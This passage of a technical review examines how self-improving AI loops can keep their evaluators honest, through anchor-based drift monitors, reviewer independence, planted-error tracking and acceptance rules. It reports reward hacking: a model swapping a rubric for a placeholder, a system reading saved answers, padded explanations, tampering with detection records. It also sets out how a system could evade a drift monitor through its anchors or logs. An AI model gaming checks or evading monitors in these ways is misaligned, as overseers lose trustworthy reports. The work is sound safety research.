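A progress chart would normally show only the rise from 60% to 78%. Under the old evaluator, the new system gains 5 points. The new evaluator adds 12 points to the old system's outputs, which haven't changed at all. That leaves 1 of the 18 points, which comes from the interaction between the two changes. If $P(s, e)$ is the pass rate of system version $s$ under evaluator version $e$, with 0 for old and 1 for new, the interaction is

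$$P(s_1, e_1) - P(s_1, e_0) - P(s_0, e_1) + P(s_0, e_0) = 78 - 65 - 72 + 60 = 1.$$

The revision raised the new system's pass rate by 13 points and the old system's by 12. With 1,000 outputs from each version, chance alone could easily produce a one-point difference.

A large interaction between system and evaluator would need explaining. Suppose the new system had scored only 61% under the old evaluator and the old system only 62% under the new one. Then 15 of the 18 points would appear only when the new evaluator scored the new system. The new evaluator might detect real improvements that the old one missed, or the new system and new evaluator might share a blind spot, and the table can't show which. Without trusted labels, the table also can't distinguish erosion from a justified repair, or real improvement from gaming.

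Gong and colleagues make the general argument for this kind of comparison in their survey of evolutionary safety. They define the change in risk after an update as the difference in risk between consecutive versions, measured by the same reference evaluator under the same test conditions. They also want that evaluator to be separate from the one that selects updates. The choice of reference slightly affects the result. In the invented table, the new system gains 5 points under the old evaluator and 6 under the new one.

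A frozen reference can also show how the live evaluator's choices affect the system. In Gong and colleagues' example, a system has two equally likely candidate updates, one causing harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%. An evaluator that always picks the second raises the risk ten percentage points above the candidates' average. Measuring this increase requires the rejected candidates, which many loops delete.

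Gong and colleagues recommend keeping earlier references and rescoring overlapping versions of the system whenever the evaluator changes. Developers can then link distant versions through a chain of comparisons, but errors accumulate along the chain. If each link has an independent standard error of one percentage point, 25 links have a combined standard error of five points. Comparing the latest version directly with the first avoids this accumulation, if the first evaluator can still judge the new outputs sensibly.

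If developers lack the resources to score every submission twice, they could randomly assign each new one to the old or the new evaluator. The difference in pass rates then estimates the effect of changing the evaluator. In a rough precedent from educational testing, *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2008) found that comparing equivalent groups produced about as much error as using a rescored anchor.

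### A test for silent changes to a judge

These comparisons only work if developers know that the evaluator has changed and still have the old version. Both conditions may fail when the judge is a commercial model that its provider updates without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor designed for this situation.

In Li's setup, a cheap judge model scores every answer from an AI product, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample. The main monitor tracks the strong judge's scores separately for each rubric and topic, because a decline in one topic can disappear in the overall average. It raises an alarm when scores fall. But scores also fall if the judge becomes stricter, and a team that misread the alarm might withdraw a perfectly good product. Li therefore added a second monitor that watches only the judge:

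1. Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores 200 anchors that already have human ratings. The average gap between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline.
2. After every five items, the current judge rescores one anchor, chosen at random.
3. A statistical test checks whether the gap has moved up or down from the baseline.

The test works like a series of bets that start with one unit of money. At each anchor, it stakes some of the money on the gap having moved in a particular direction. Let $x_i$ be the distance of the $i$-th gap from the baseline in that direction, and $\lambda_i$ the size of the stake, which may depend only on earlier anchors. After $n$ anchors the money has grown or shrunk to

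$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda_i x_i).$$

If the judge has not changed, $x_i$ averages zero and the bets are fair. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that $W_n$ ever reaches a level $c$ to $1/c$, however long the betting continues. Li runs ten series of bets, one for each of two directions on each of five rubrics, and raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches 100 in any of them. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

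An ordinary significance test doesn't give this protection, because its error rate holds only if the data are tested once. Li compared the betting test with a rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every anchor, which the paper calls the industry default. The z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. A classical method calibrated in advance kept false alarms to 8% but caught a subtle change in only 8% of runs.

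The betting test's guarantee depends on an exact baseline. Li treats the baseline as exact because it is the average of the original judge's saved scores over all the anchors. If a live judge gives different scores on repeated calls, one saved score per anchor is only an estimate, and a small error in the baseline could cause a false alarm in a long enough run. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce this error.

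Li's last component is a rule that uses the timing of the two alarms. If the anchor alarm sounds before the main alarm, or no more than $W$ items after it, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm has not sounded by $W$ items later, the verdict is that the system changed.

### How well it worked

Li ran the monitor on streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. The first dataset contained answers from AI assistants and the second contained text summaries, both with human ratings. In one real change, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. In the other, the model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt. The table shows how often the monitor correctly identified a change in the judge.

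| Change to the judge | Anchors | Window $W$ | AI answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | 50, one every 20 items | 50 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Different model | 200, one every 5 items | 50 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 items | 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 items | 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

(A separate comparison in the paper gives 97% instead of 60 of 60, perhaps because it excludes two runs in which the alarm came before the change.)

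The change of model is the better guide to erosion, because it made the judge more lenient, raising average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main monitor looks only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't set it off. Li points out that this partly explains why none of these runs produced a false alarm about the system. It also leaves the anchors as the only protection against a more lenient judge. On the AI answers, the anchors took a median of 498 items to raise the alarm, or about 100 rescored anchors. A self-improving loop could accept a lot of unsound work in that time.

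The stricter prompt is a harder test of the attribution rule because it pushes the main monitor toward a false alarm about the system. In half of the 120 runs, the system had also become worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict for these runs too, because nobody can trust the main monitor while its judge is unreliable. That is reasonable, but 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on the AI answers left a real decline in the system undiagnosed, so a "judge" verdict does not show that the system is fine.

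### Why the anchors have to react first

A judge that becomes stricter affects both monitors, since both use its scores. The result is a race. If $\tau_{\text{main}}$ and $\tau_{\text{anchor}}$ are the times of the two alarms, the chance of wrongly blaming the system for a change in the judge is

$$\Pr(\tau_{\text{main}} + W < \tau_{\text{anchor}}).$$

Li showed that a monitor with too few anchors can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system. The test artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used a window of 50 items. With 200 anchors, one every five items, the median delay was 120 items, and the monitor attributed the change to the system in none of the 60 runs on AI answers. With 50 anchors, one every 20 items, the median delay was 420 items, and the monitor detected a change in all 60 runs but wrongly attributed it to the system in 48.

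Improving the main monitor makes wrong verdicts against the system more common unless the anchors improve too. As Li strengthened the main monitor, mostly by having the strong judge score more items, the share of runs that ended in a wrong verdict against the system rose from 3% to 33%. Widening the window reduces these errors without requiring more anchors, but it delays every correct verdict against the system. The full setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, and the anchors accounted for roughly a third of that.

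A self-improving loop could avoid the race if its developers know when the evaluator changes and rescore all 200 anchors before the new version judges anything. They would still need to rescore regularly to catch unannounced updates by a model provider. The system and the evaluator may also change in the same round of such a loop, so the case that Li's rule doesn't try to separate could be common.

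### What an average can miss

Li's test reacts to changes in the average gap, but a judge can change many verdicts without changing the average. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correctness score moved by less than 0.01, yet the two models gave the same score to only 70% of the AI answers.

Averaging the gap over sound and unsound anchors can hide erosion. For example, an anchor set might have 100 sound and 100 unsound items. The old judge passes 90 of the sound ones and 10 of the unsound ones, while the new judge passes 80 and 20. Both pass 100 items, so the average gap from the labels is zero each time, even though the false-positive rate has doubled. Separate tests on the sound and unsound anchors would reveal the change, but each would have only half the anchors and take longer to detect anything. Li made a similar compromise by pooling anchors across topics,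 which makes it harder to notice a judge that has changed only on, say, programming questions.

### How anchor sets wear out

The system's output cannot affect an anchor set, so the set also contains no information about new kinds of output. For example, old anchors would have missed the inflation in Zhou's self-training experiment because the judge that accepted the more convincing wrong answers was frozen.

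Anchors can also be too easy. If a pass mark drops from 7 to 6, only work that scores between the two gets a different verdict. A set of 200 anchors with five items in that range can show at most five changed verdicts, and a set of obvious successes and failures would show none. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, a study of how to monitor markers, recommends a large set of shared answers that covers the full range of scores. For a pass-or-fail evaluator, adding items near the threshold would make sense. As judges improve, more of the set becomes easy, so it needs harder cases.

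Anchors can also leak into a judge's training data. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* notes that a common item in educational testing can become easier because students have seen it or because teaching has changed. A judge trained on the anchors may likewise reproduce their labels without judging new work any better, and its small gap would then be falsely reassuring. Keeping the anchors private reduces this risk. Li's AI answers came from the open-source dataset HelpSteer2, so a provider could have trained later models on them.

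Labels can also become outdated. A judge updated to understand a new version of a programming library may rightly disagree with labels from two years earlier, and Li's test would still count this as drift. Li suggests relabelling the anchors from time to time, but the labellers may have drifted too. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of markers of a national writing exam between 2002 and 2014 and found that individual markers' characteristics were not stable. New labellers should therefore score some old anchors whose quality isn't in dispute, just as TIMSS markers score old answers.

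Even a private, up-to-date set wears out if developers keep using it to choose between evaluators. Imagine 201 worthless judges that guess at random on 200 pass-or-fail anchors. A developer sees only each judge's total score. The developer reverses every verdict of the judges that got fewer than half right, then combines all 201 by majority vote. This panel will agree with about 79% of the anchor labels, but with only 50% of the labels on new items. With $k$ judges and $n$ anchors, the panel's expected accuracy on the anchors is approximately

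$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developer never saw a single label, but the 201 totals contained enough information to fit them. Doubling the number of anchors only doubles the number of judges that it takes to reach the same false accuracy.

Statisticians have developed a partial remedy called a reusable holdout. Developers work with a separate development set and can query the anchors only through a program. The program reveals an anchor score, with a little random noise added, only when that score differs noticeably from the development score. Each query then reveals less about the anchors, so they stay useful for more revisions, though not for an unlimited number. The noise also makes small changes harder to detect, which matters with only 200 anchors.

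Li used the anchors only to monitor the judge, which avoids this problem. But if developers kept editing a judge until the alarm stopped, the lack of an alarm would no longer be much evidence that the judge's standards had held. Loops that use anchors to choose evaluators, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does, need a separate set of anchors for monitoring.

### If the system can see or choose the anchors

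Both of Li's real changes came from outside the system under review. Li's proof that only the judge can change the anchor scores still holds when a system can edit its judge, but the system can then influence those scores by editing the judge.

For example, a system that can see the anchors could add them to the judge's prompt as worked examples, with the right verdicts. The judge would still match the human labels on the anchors while becoming more lenient on everything else. Selection can again produce this without intent if the loop keeps revised judges that raise the system's scores and don't trigger the anchor alarm.

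Hiding the labels may not be enough, because anchors repeat, and a system that can read the judge's logs could identify them by looking for duplicates. Li's streams of 1,200 items, for example, included about 240 rescorings of 200 anchors, so some anchors must have appeared more than once. Gong and colleagues also warn that systems may behave differently when they expect an evaluation. The system therefore must not have access to the logs, the labels or the test, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's interference with its own detection records suggests.

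If the system chooses the anchors, it can hide some kinds of drift without tampering with any labels. A set containing only work that the old judge passed can't reveal greater leniency, because a more lenient judge can at most pass everything again. Any reversed verdicts would make the new judge look stricter. Someone outside the loop should draw the anchors at random from all submissions, including rejected ones, and add more from near the passing threshold.

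Replacing the anchors can also hide drift if each new set gets a new baseline, because small steps toward leniency can add up unnoticed, as they can when a gate compares each evaluator only with its predecessor. When TIMSS replaces material, it keeps eight blocks and introduces six new ones, so each assessment overlaps with the last. A loop could likewise retire only some of its anchors and keep the original judge's scores on the rest as a permanent baseline.

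Nobody in Li's experiments tried to defeat the monitor. A direct test would let a system revise its judge under four conditions: it cannot see the anchors, sees only the total score, sees the items, or chooses the items. People outside the loop would keep a second, secret anchor set and add newly labelled outputs to it throughout the run. If the judge's false-positive rate rose on the secret set while the visible anchors showed no drift, the loop would have learned to pass the drift test.

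## Tests of independent review, acceptance rules and false-positive tracking

Frozen references can reveal that a judge has changed, but they don't help when a judge has made the same mistakes all along. Developers often add a second reviewer to catch those mistakes, which works only if the second reviewer makes different ones. Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee this, since both models may accept the same flawed submissions. Even two copies of one model may disagree usefully if only one of them can run the code.

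### Measuring whether reviewers are independent

Two reviewers are independent, in the sense that matters here, if one reviewer's mistake does not make the other's more likely. To measure this, developers can give both reviewers the same unsound items and compare the share that both accept with the product of their separate false-positive rates:

$$L = \frac{\Pr(\text{both accept} \mid \text{unsound})}{\mathrm{FPR}_1 \cdot \mathrm{FPR}_2}.$$

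Suppose each reviewer accepts 10% of unsound work. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 1% of it, and $L = 1$. If both accept the same 6%, then $L = 6$, and requiring two approvals lowers the false-positive rate from 10% to 6% instead of 1%.

The ratio $L$ can look alarming when errors are rare. If both reviewers have the same false-positive rate $f$ and their errors have a correlation of $\phi$, then $L = 1 + \phi(1-f)/f$. With $\phi = 0.4$, the ratio is 2.6 when $f$ is 20% and 8.6 when $f$ is 5%. The pair with the 5% rate is still safer, because both reviewers accept the same unsound work only 2.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the other pair. Reports of the ratio should therefore include this joint rate.

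In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured this for a panel of three small judges: a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They took claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made false versions by changing a number, a name or another attribute. The judges received only the claim. The comparison covers only the false claims that GPT-4o, a more capable model, had rejected, because some of the others might be too obscure for any judge to reject. The counts below were calculated from the reported percentages.

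| Detail changed | False claims | All three judges accepted | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 214 | 34 (15.9%) | 11 | 3.1 |
| Name | 286 | 9 (3.1%) | 0.5 | 18.1 |
| Other attribute | 296 | 1 (0.3%) | 0.02 | 54.5 |

The largest ratio comes from a single claim. The number claims matter most in practice, because all three judges accepted about one in six of them.

These judges may share a bias, or they may lack the same facts. GPT-4o's verdicts only partly separate these explanations, because a larger model may know something that all three small models don't. The panel accepts false claims together in either case, but missing facts are easier to fix than a bias. When Zhou and Lin gave the same judges a trusted reference for each claim, the panel no longer unanimously accepted any claim with a false number or name. This test was a best case, because the references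 directly contradicted the changed details. On 190 false scientific claims, where the judges had to read a published abstract, unanimous acceptances fell from ten to none, although the judges' remaining errors were still correlated.

References also made the panel worse at rejecting claims that contradicted themselves. A majority of the judges accepted such claims 1.3% of the time without a reference and about 14% of the time with one. The judges may have focused on comparing the claim with the reference and missed the contradiction within the claim.

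If looking up a reference for every claim is impractical, developers can check only the claims that a majority of judges accepts. In held-out tests, this reduced the false-positive rate from 42.7% to zero for numbers and from 11.9% to zero for names. The true-positive rates stayed at 58.1% for numbers and 63.9% for names because nobody rechecked the rejected claims. Checking only the claims on which the judges disagreed left a false-positive rate of 20.1% for numbers, because that rule misses false claims that every judge accepts.

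### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine larger judges from seven model families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

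$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

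People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But this disagreement doesn't explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 votes on a separate task of choosing the better of two answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

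Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Similarly, the three-family panel in the self-training experiments was barely stricter than its strictest member. Kohli also cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 models and found that on some benchmarks they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

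A separate problem is self-preference, in which a judge favors text it wrote. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, cites Panickssery and colleagues (2024) as having documented it. Using another company's model as the judge is a sensible precaution, but the two models can still miss the same mistake even if neither favors the other's work.

### Tracking the false-positive rate

To track the false-positive rate, developers mix items known to be unsound into ordinary submissions, record how many pass, and repeat this for each version of the evaluator. They can then estimate how much unsound work gets through, even when anchor monitoring detects no shift in the evaluator's scores.

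If the evaluator accepts none of $n$ planted items, the upper limit on its false-positive rate at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test finds no errors in 300 items, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 1%. With 50 items the bound is almost 6%, so a clean result on a few dozen items is weak evidence that the error rate is low.

Comparing two versions takes more items. The table gives the number needed per version for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and separate items for each version.

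| Old rate | New rate | Planted items per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

The lower an evaluator's false-positive rate, the harder it is to detect that the rate has doubled. Testing the old and new versions on the same items can make this much easier. If every changed verdict goes from rejection to acceptance, about 160 shared items are enough to distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate. More items are needed if verdicts change in both directions.

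A larger sample doesn't help if the planted errors are the wrong kind. In Zhou and Lin's tests, the majority verdicts of the same three small judges, made without references, had very different false-positive rates on different kinds of false claim.

| Kind of false claim | True claims accepted (TPR) | False claims accepted (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 58.1% | 42.7% |
| Contradicted by a scientific paper | 59.5% | 21.1% |
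| Changed name | 63.9% | 11.9% |
| Contrary to common sense | 76.7% | 2.9% |
| Self-contradictory | 55.2% | 1.3% |

A developer who planted only self-contradictions would have reported a rate of about 1% for judges that accepted 43% of the wrong numbers.

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones in a self-improving loop. Developers usually plant an error by changing one detail of a sound item, and that detail may clash with the rest. The evaluator has also rejected the system's obvious errors in earlier rounds, and the system has built on those that passed. Developers can make the planted set more realistic by adding unsound work they later find among accepted submissions, but the set will still lack errors nobody has found.

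The mix of errors a panel reviews also changes. Zhou and Lin took a panel that had seemed safe on self-contradictory claims and gradually replaced those claims with other kinds of false claims. When all of them had been replaced with wrong numbers, the panel's false-positive rate was 42.9%. When only a tenth had been replaced, a fresh audit of 95 true and 95 false claims flagged the panel in nine of ten trials if the new errors involved numbers, but in only three of ten if they involved names.

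Tracking also needs items known to be sound, because an evaluator that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero. Zhou and Lin tested scientific claims with references from a deliberately weak search method. The false-positive rate fell from 21.1% to 1.6%, but the true-positive rate also fell, from 59.5% to 29.5%. In the invented batch of 300 sound and 700 unsound submissions, these changes would reduce the unsound share of accepted work from 45% to 11%, but the evaluator would also accept 90 fewer sound submissions, a loss that the false-positive rate doesn't measure.

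### Deciding whether a change is a real improvement

Even a sound evaluator gives noisy scores, so a loop also needs a rule for deciding when a higher score is good enough. Suppose it applies a test that accepts a useless change 5% of the time. If it tries 20 useless changes and the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

Many loops use a much weaker rule, which is to keep any change that raises the score on a small set of tasks. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a stricter one:

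1. Run the old and new versions on the same tasks, and ignore tasks that both solve or both fail.
2. Start with one unit of money and stake half of it on each remaining task. Multiply the money by 1.5 if only the new version solved the task, and by 0.5 if only the old one did.
3. Accept the change as soon as the money reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

If the change is useless, the bets are at best fair, as in the betting test for a changed judge, so the running total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it.

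However, the 5% limit applies to each change, not to the whole run. Over 20 useless changes, the chance of at least one mistake can still be as high as 64%. Raising the threshold from 20 to 400 would limit the chance for the whole run to 5%, because $20 \times 1/400 = 0.05$. A change would then need at least 15 straight wins instead of 8. ZayxShawn tried a different correction across the whole run and found that it sometimes missed the only real improvement.

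In one experiment, a separate model proposed edits to the prompt of a small Qwen model, which included a harmful instruction. Removing that instruction was the only large improvement available. PACE accepted that edit in all five runs and accepted no others. The keep-if-higher rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of those edits brought no gain on a separate set of 120 problems.

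In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find. The keep-if-higher rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE averaged fewer than one. The needless changes lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but did no overall damage to the largest. Each condition had three to five runs, with models of at most 3 billion parameters. Testing on the separate problems could also mislabel a small gain as useless.

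PACE also rejects many small improvements. A change must be at least eight wins ahead to reach the threshold, which is a gain of 20 percentage points on the loop's 40 tasks if each task counts once. Adding tasks would not completely solve this. Because PACE bets half the money each time, the total tends to shrink unless the new version wins about 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. A version that wins 60% of them is better than the old one but will probably fail the test. Smaller bets would let it pass eventually, after many more tasks.

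Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, set a limit for the whole run by giving each update a share of one total error allowance. Their rule has two gates. A new version must gain enough on tasks that the old one failed, and its performance on tasks that the old one handled well must not change much. If $Z$ is the failure rate, $G$ the failed tasks' contribution to the overall gain, and $\delta$ the largest average change allowed on the other tasks, then

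$$\text{overall gain} \ge G - (1 - Z)\delta.$$

Suppose a system fails 20% of its tasks and $\delta$ is 0.05. The other 80% could lose up to 4 percentage points (0.05 × 80), so the failed tasks must contribute a gain of more than 4. Once the failure rate drops to 4%, the possible loss is 4.8 points (0.05 × 96), but fixing every failure would gain only 4. The rule would then reject even a perfect successor. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest allowed loss, can avoid this problem.

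Both methods protect against noise but not against a biased evaluator. If a judge reliably prefers long answers, a change that only makes answers longer will pass the test, and more data will make the wrong decision more certain. Cai and colleagues' guarantees also assume a fixed reward, so they don't cover a loop that revises its evaluator.

### Mechanical checks that outrank a judge

One of Wahi's loops was meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. A model rewrote the judge's instructions, and the loop kept the version whose ratings came closest to those of human experts. In an early prototype, the model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the scoring code filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the placeholder.

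In this real case, a loop chose a worse evaluator because it looked better on a proxy. A rule treating a missing rating as a failure would have prevented this without any judgement about code quality.

Wahi later spent six rounds calibrating the judge on 54 code directories.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
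| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added verification steps | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting a rubric achieves little, but that making the judge explain itself before scoring does help. The evidence is thin. The judge's scores matched the reference labels exactly on 25 directories in round 1 and 28 in round 6, and each figure comes from a single run. People had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39. The sixth round may therefore have brought the judge closer to that model rather than to people.

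In PROCTOR, Wahi's current design for improving prompts, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change, and a third, the Teacher, reviews it. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved changes. No component may both propose and apply a change.

Before the Teacher sees a draft, mechanical checks limit the number of edits and examples, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still produces the required output format. The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection by these checks. After an approved change, the coordinator reruns the training cases and undoes the change if the pass rate falls. Because a change must pass every stage, adding a check can lower but not raise the share of unsound changes that are accepted, though it can also block sound ones.

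Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals:

- Six changes lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.
- Three told the system to use tools it should not have used.
- Two contained too many examples.
- One was the placeholder rubric.
- One involved a test case that no honest system could pass.

The reruns caught six changes that lowered the pass rate, all of which the Teacher had approved. No single category of text check caught as many. The two rejections for too many examples seem to have happened because two rule files disagreed, with the drafting model's instructions allowing three examples and the check allowing one. The count also includes the placeholder case, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

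Impossible test cases can expose cheating. One contract suite accidentally required the system to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, so its perfect score of 47 out of 47 showed that it had been reading saved answers. Without access to those answers, it passed 68.1% of the cases. Wahi now plants impossible cases deliberately, though a system that recognised one could fail it on purpose to avoid detection.

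### What mechanical checks miss

A mechanical check catches only the faults its author anticipated, so a scan for known ways of asking for file access will miss a new wording. Other faults have no fixed form. In one of Wahi's loops, the model learned to fill its explanations with terms the judge rewarded, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, though the model got no better at finding defects. The text broke no rule, and a rerun with the same judge would have shown the same gain.

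Wrong labels cause a similar problem. A data-processing bug labeled some contracts as compliant even though they broke tax rules. The system correctly flagged one of them, the judge counted this as an error, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Rerunning the tests could not expose the mistake because they used the same wrong labels.

PROCTOR's rerun also keeps any change that doesn't lower the pass rate. Several of its test suites have fewer than 20 cases, and most results come from single runs, so a useless change could easily survive. PACE addresses this weakness, but on suites that small it would accept little except very large gains.

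The drafting model can also still persuade the Teacher. The Teacher can reject a draft up to three times, and the drafting model retains each objection, so a third draft may be better overall or only better suited to this Teacher.

### An outside supervisor

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside supervisor model, in a mostly advisory role, to two existing systems, AZR and R-Zero. In both systems, a model sets itself coding or mathematics tasks and trains on its attempts. The supervisor comments on the tasks, reasoning, answers and test results, and a summary of its comments goes into the system's prompt for the next round. The original verifier still supplies the correctness reward.

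The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded. The fixed prompt contained similar safety rules but no feedback.

| System | Before self-training | Self-training alone | With a fixed prompt | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 8B | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |
| AZR-Coder, 7B | 18.2% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| AZR-Coder, 3B | 15.6% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% |

The supervisor lowered the rate in all six systems tested, and average coding and mathematics scores changed by less than two points. But it did not always undo the harm from self-training, as the last row shows. The 8B R-Zero system resisted reward hacking in 73.2% of 41 test cases with the supervisor, compared with 34.1% without it and 43.9% with the fixed prompt. The reported averages cover repeated evaluations, which don't show how much results would differ between separate training runs.

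The most useful feedback depended least on the supervisor's opinion. Removing feedback on test results, which consisted of pass and fail statistics, worsened performance by an average of 14.3%, while removing feedback on any other stage worsened it by 1.7% to 6.2%. As with the references for small judges, much of the benefit seems to come from evidence that someone can check.

ANCHOR's supervisor is outside the training loop, but its errors may not be independent of those made by the systems it advised, because all of them were Qwen models. Shi and colleagues describe the overhead as moderate, and rounds took only slightly longer in most cases, but the supervisor occupied four of the server's eight processors in all but the 14B experiments. Reviewing only 30% to 40% of the material achieved most of the gain.

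### Who may revise the evaluator

An adviser like ANCHOR's can be useful without the power to change the standard, but somebody needs that power because evaluators contain mistakes. None of these experiments compares different rules about who holds it while keeping the rest of the system the same, so the trade-offs below are based partly on reasoning rather than test results.

| Who may revise the evaluator | Main advantage | Main cost |
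|---|---|---|
| Nobody during a run | Scores stay comparable | Known mistakes keep influencing selection |
| The loop, if a fixed anchor set approves | Fast correction | Erosion on work unlike the anchors |
| One model proposes and another approves | No single model can complete a bad revision | Both may share a blind spot |
| People outside the loop | Approval need not depend on the system's score | Labour, delay and limits to human expertise |

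If nobody could correct Wahi's mislabelled tax cases until the end of a run, each round could remove more good rules. But a loop with permission to relabel cases could also wrongly relabel those its system handles poorly. A compromise is to pause disputed cases immediately and let someone outside the loop decide whether to relabel them. The loop would need a limit on how many cases it could pause, because otherwise it could pause every hard one.

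Human approval can take many hours if it includes a proper measurement. Distinguishing a 5% false-positive rate from 10% takes about 435 unsound items per version, and tracking the true-positive rate would take a similar number of sound items. At ten minutes each, labelling 870 new items takes 145 hours. Reusing items saves most of that work but makes leaks more likely. A team that revises its evaluator every week would probably have to use smaller samples and accept that it could miss a doubling of the error rate.

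Using models as reviewers saves labour, but a model independent of the system may be less capable. For example, judges that commit to their own answers first fail when they can't solve the task. Greater capability doesn't guarantee better review, though. A panel of much larger models unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, while the panel of smaller models did so for ten. ANCHOR's stronger supervisors brought only modest gains.

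A weaker reviewer can still do well with the right evidence. The small judges that accepted 43% of wrong numbers accepted none once they had trusted references. Whoever proposes a revision could likewise supply the disputed submission, the old and new verdicts, and a test or source that shows which verdict is right. Even a weak reviewer could quickly use this evidence to check a wrong file name or label. There may be no such test for a disputed research plan or safety argument, so the reviewer would have to understand the work well enough to judge it.
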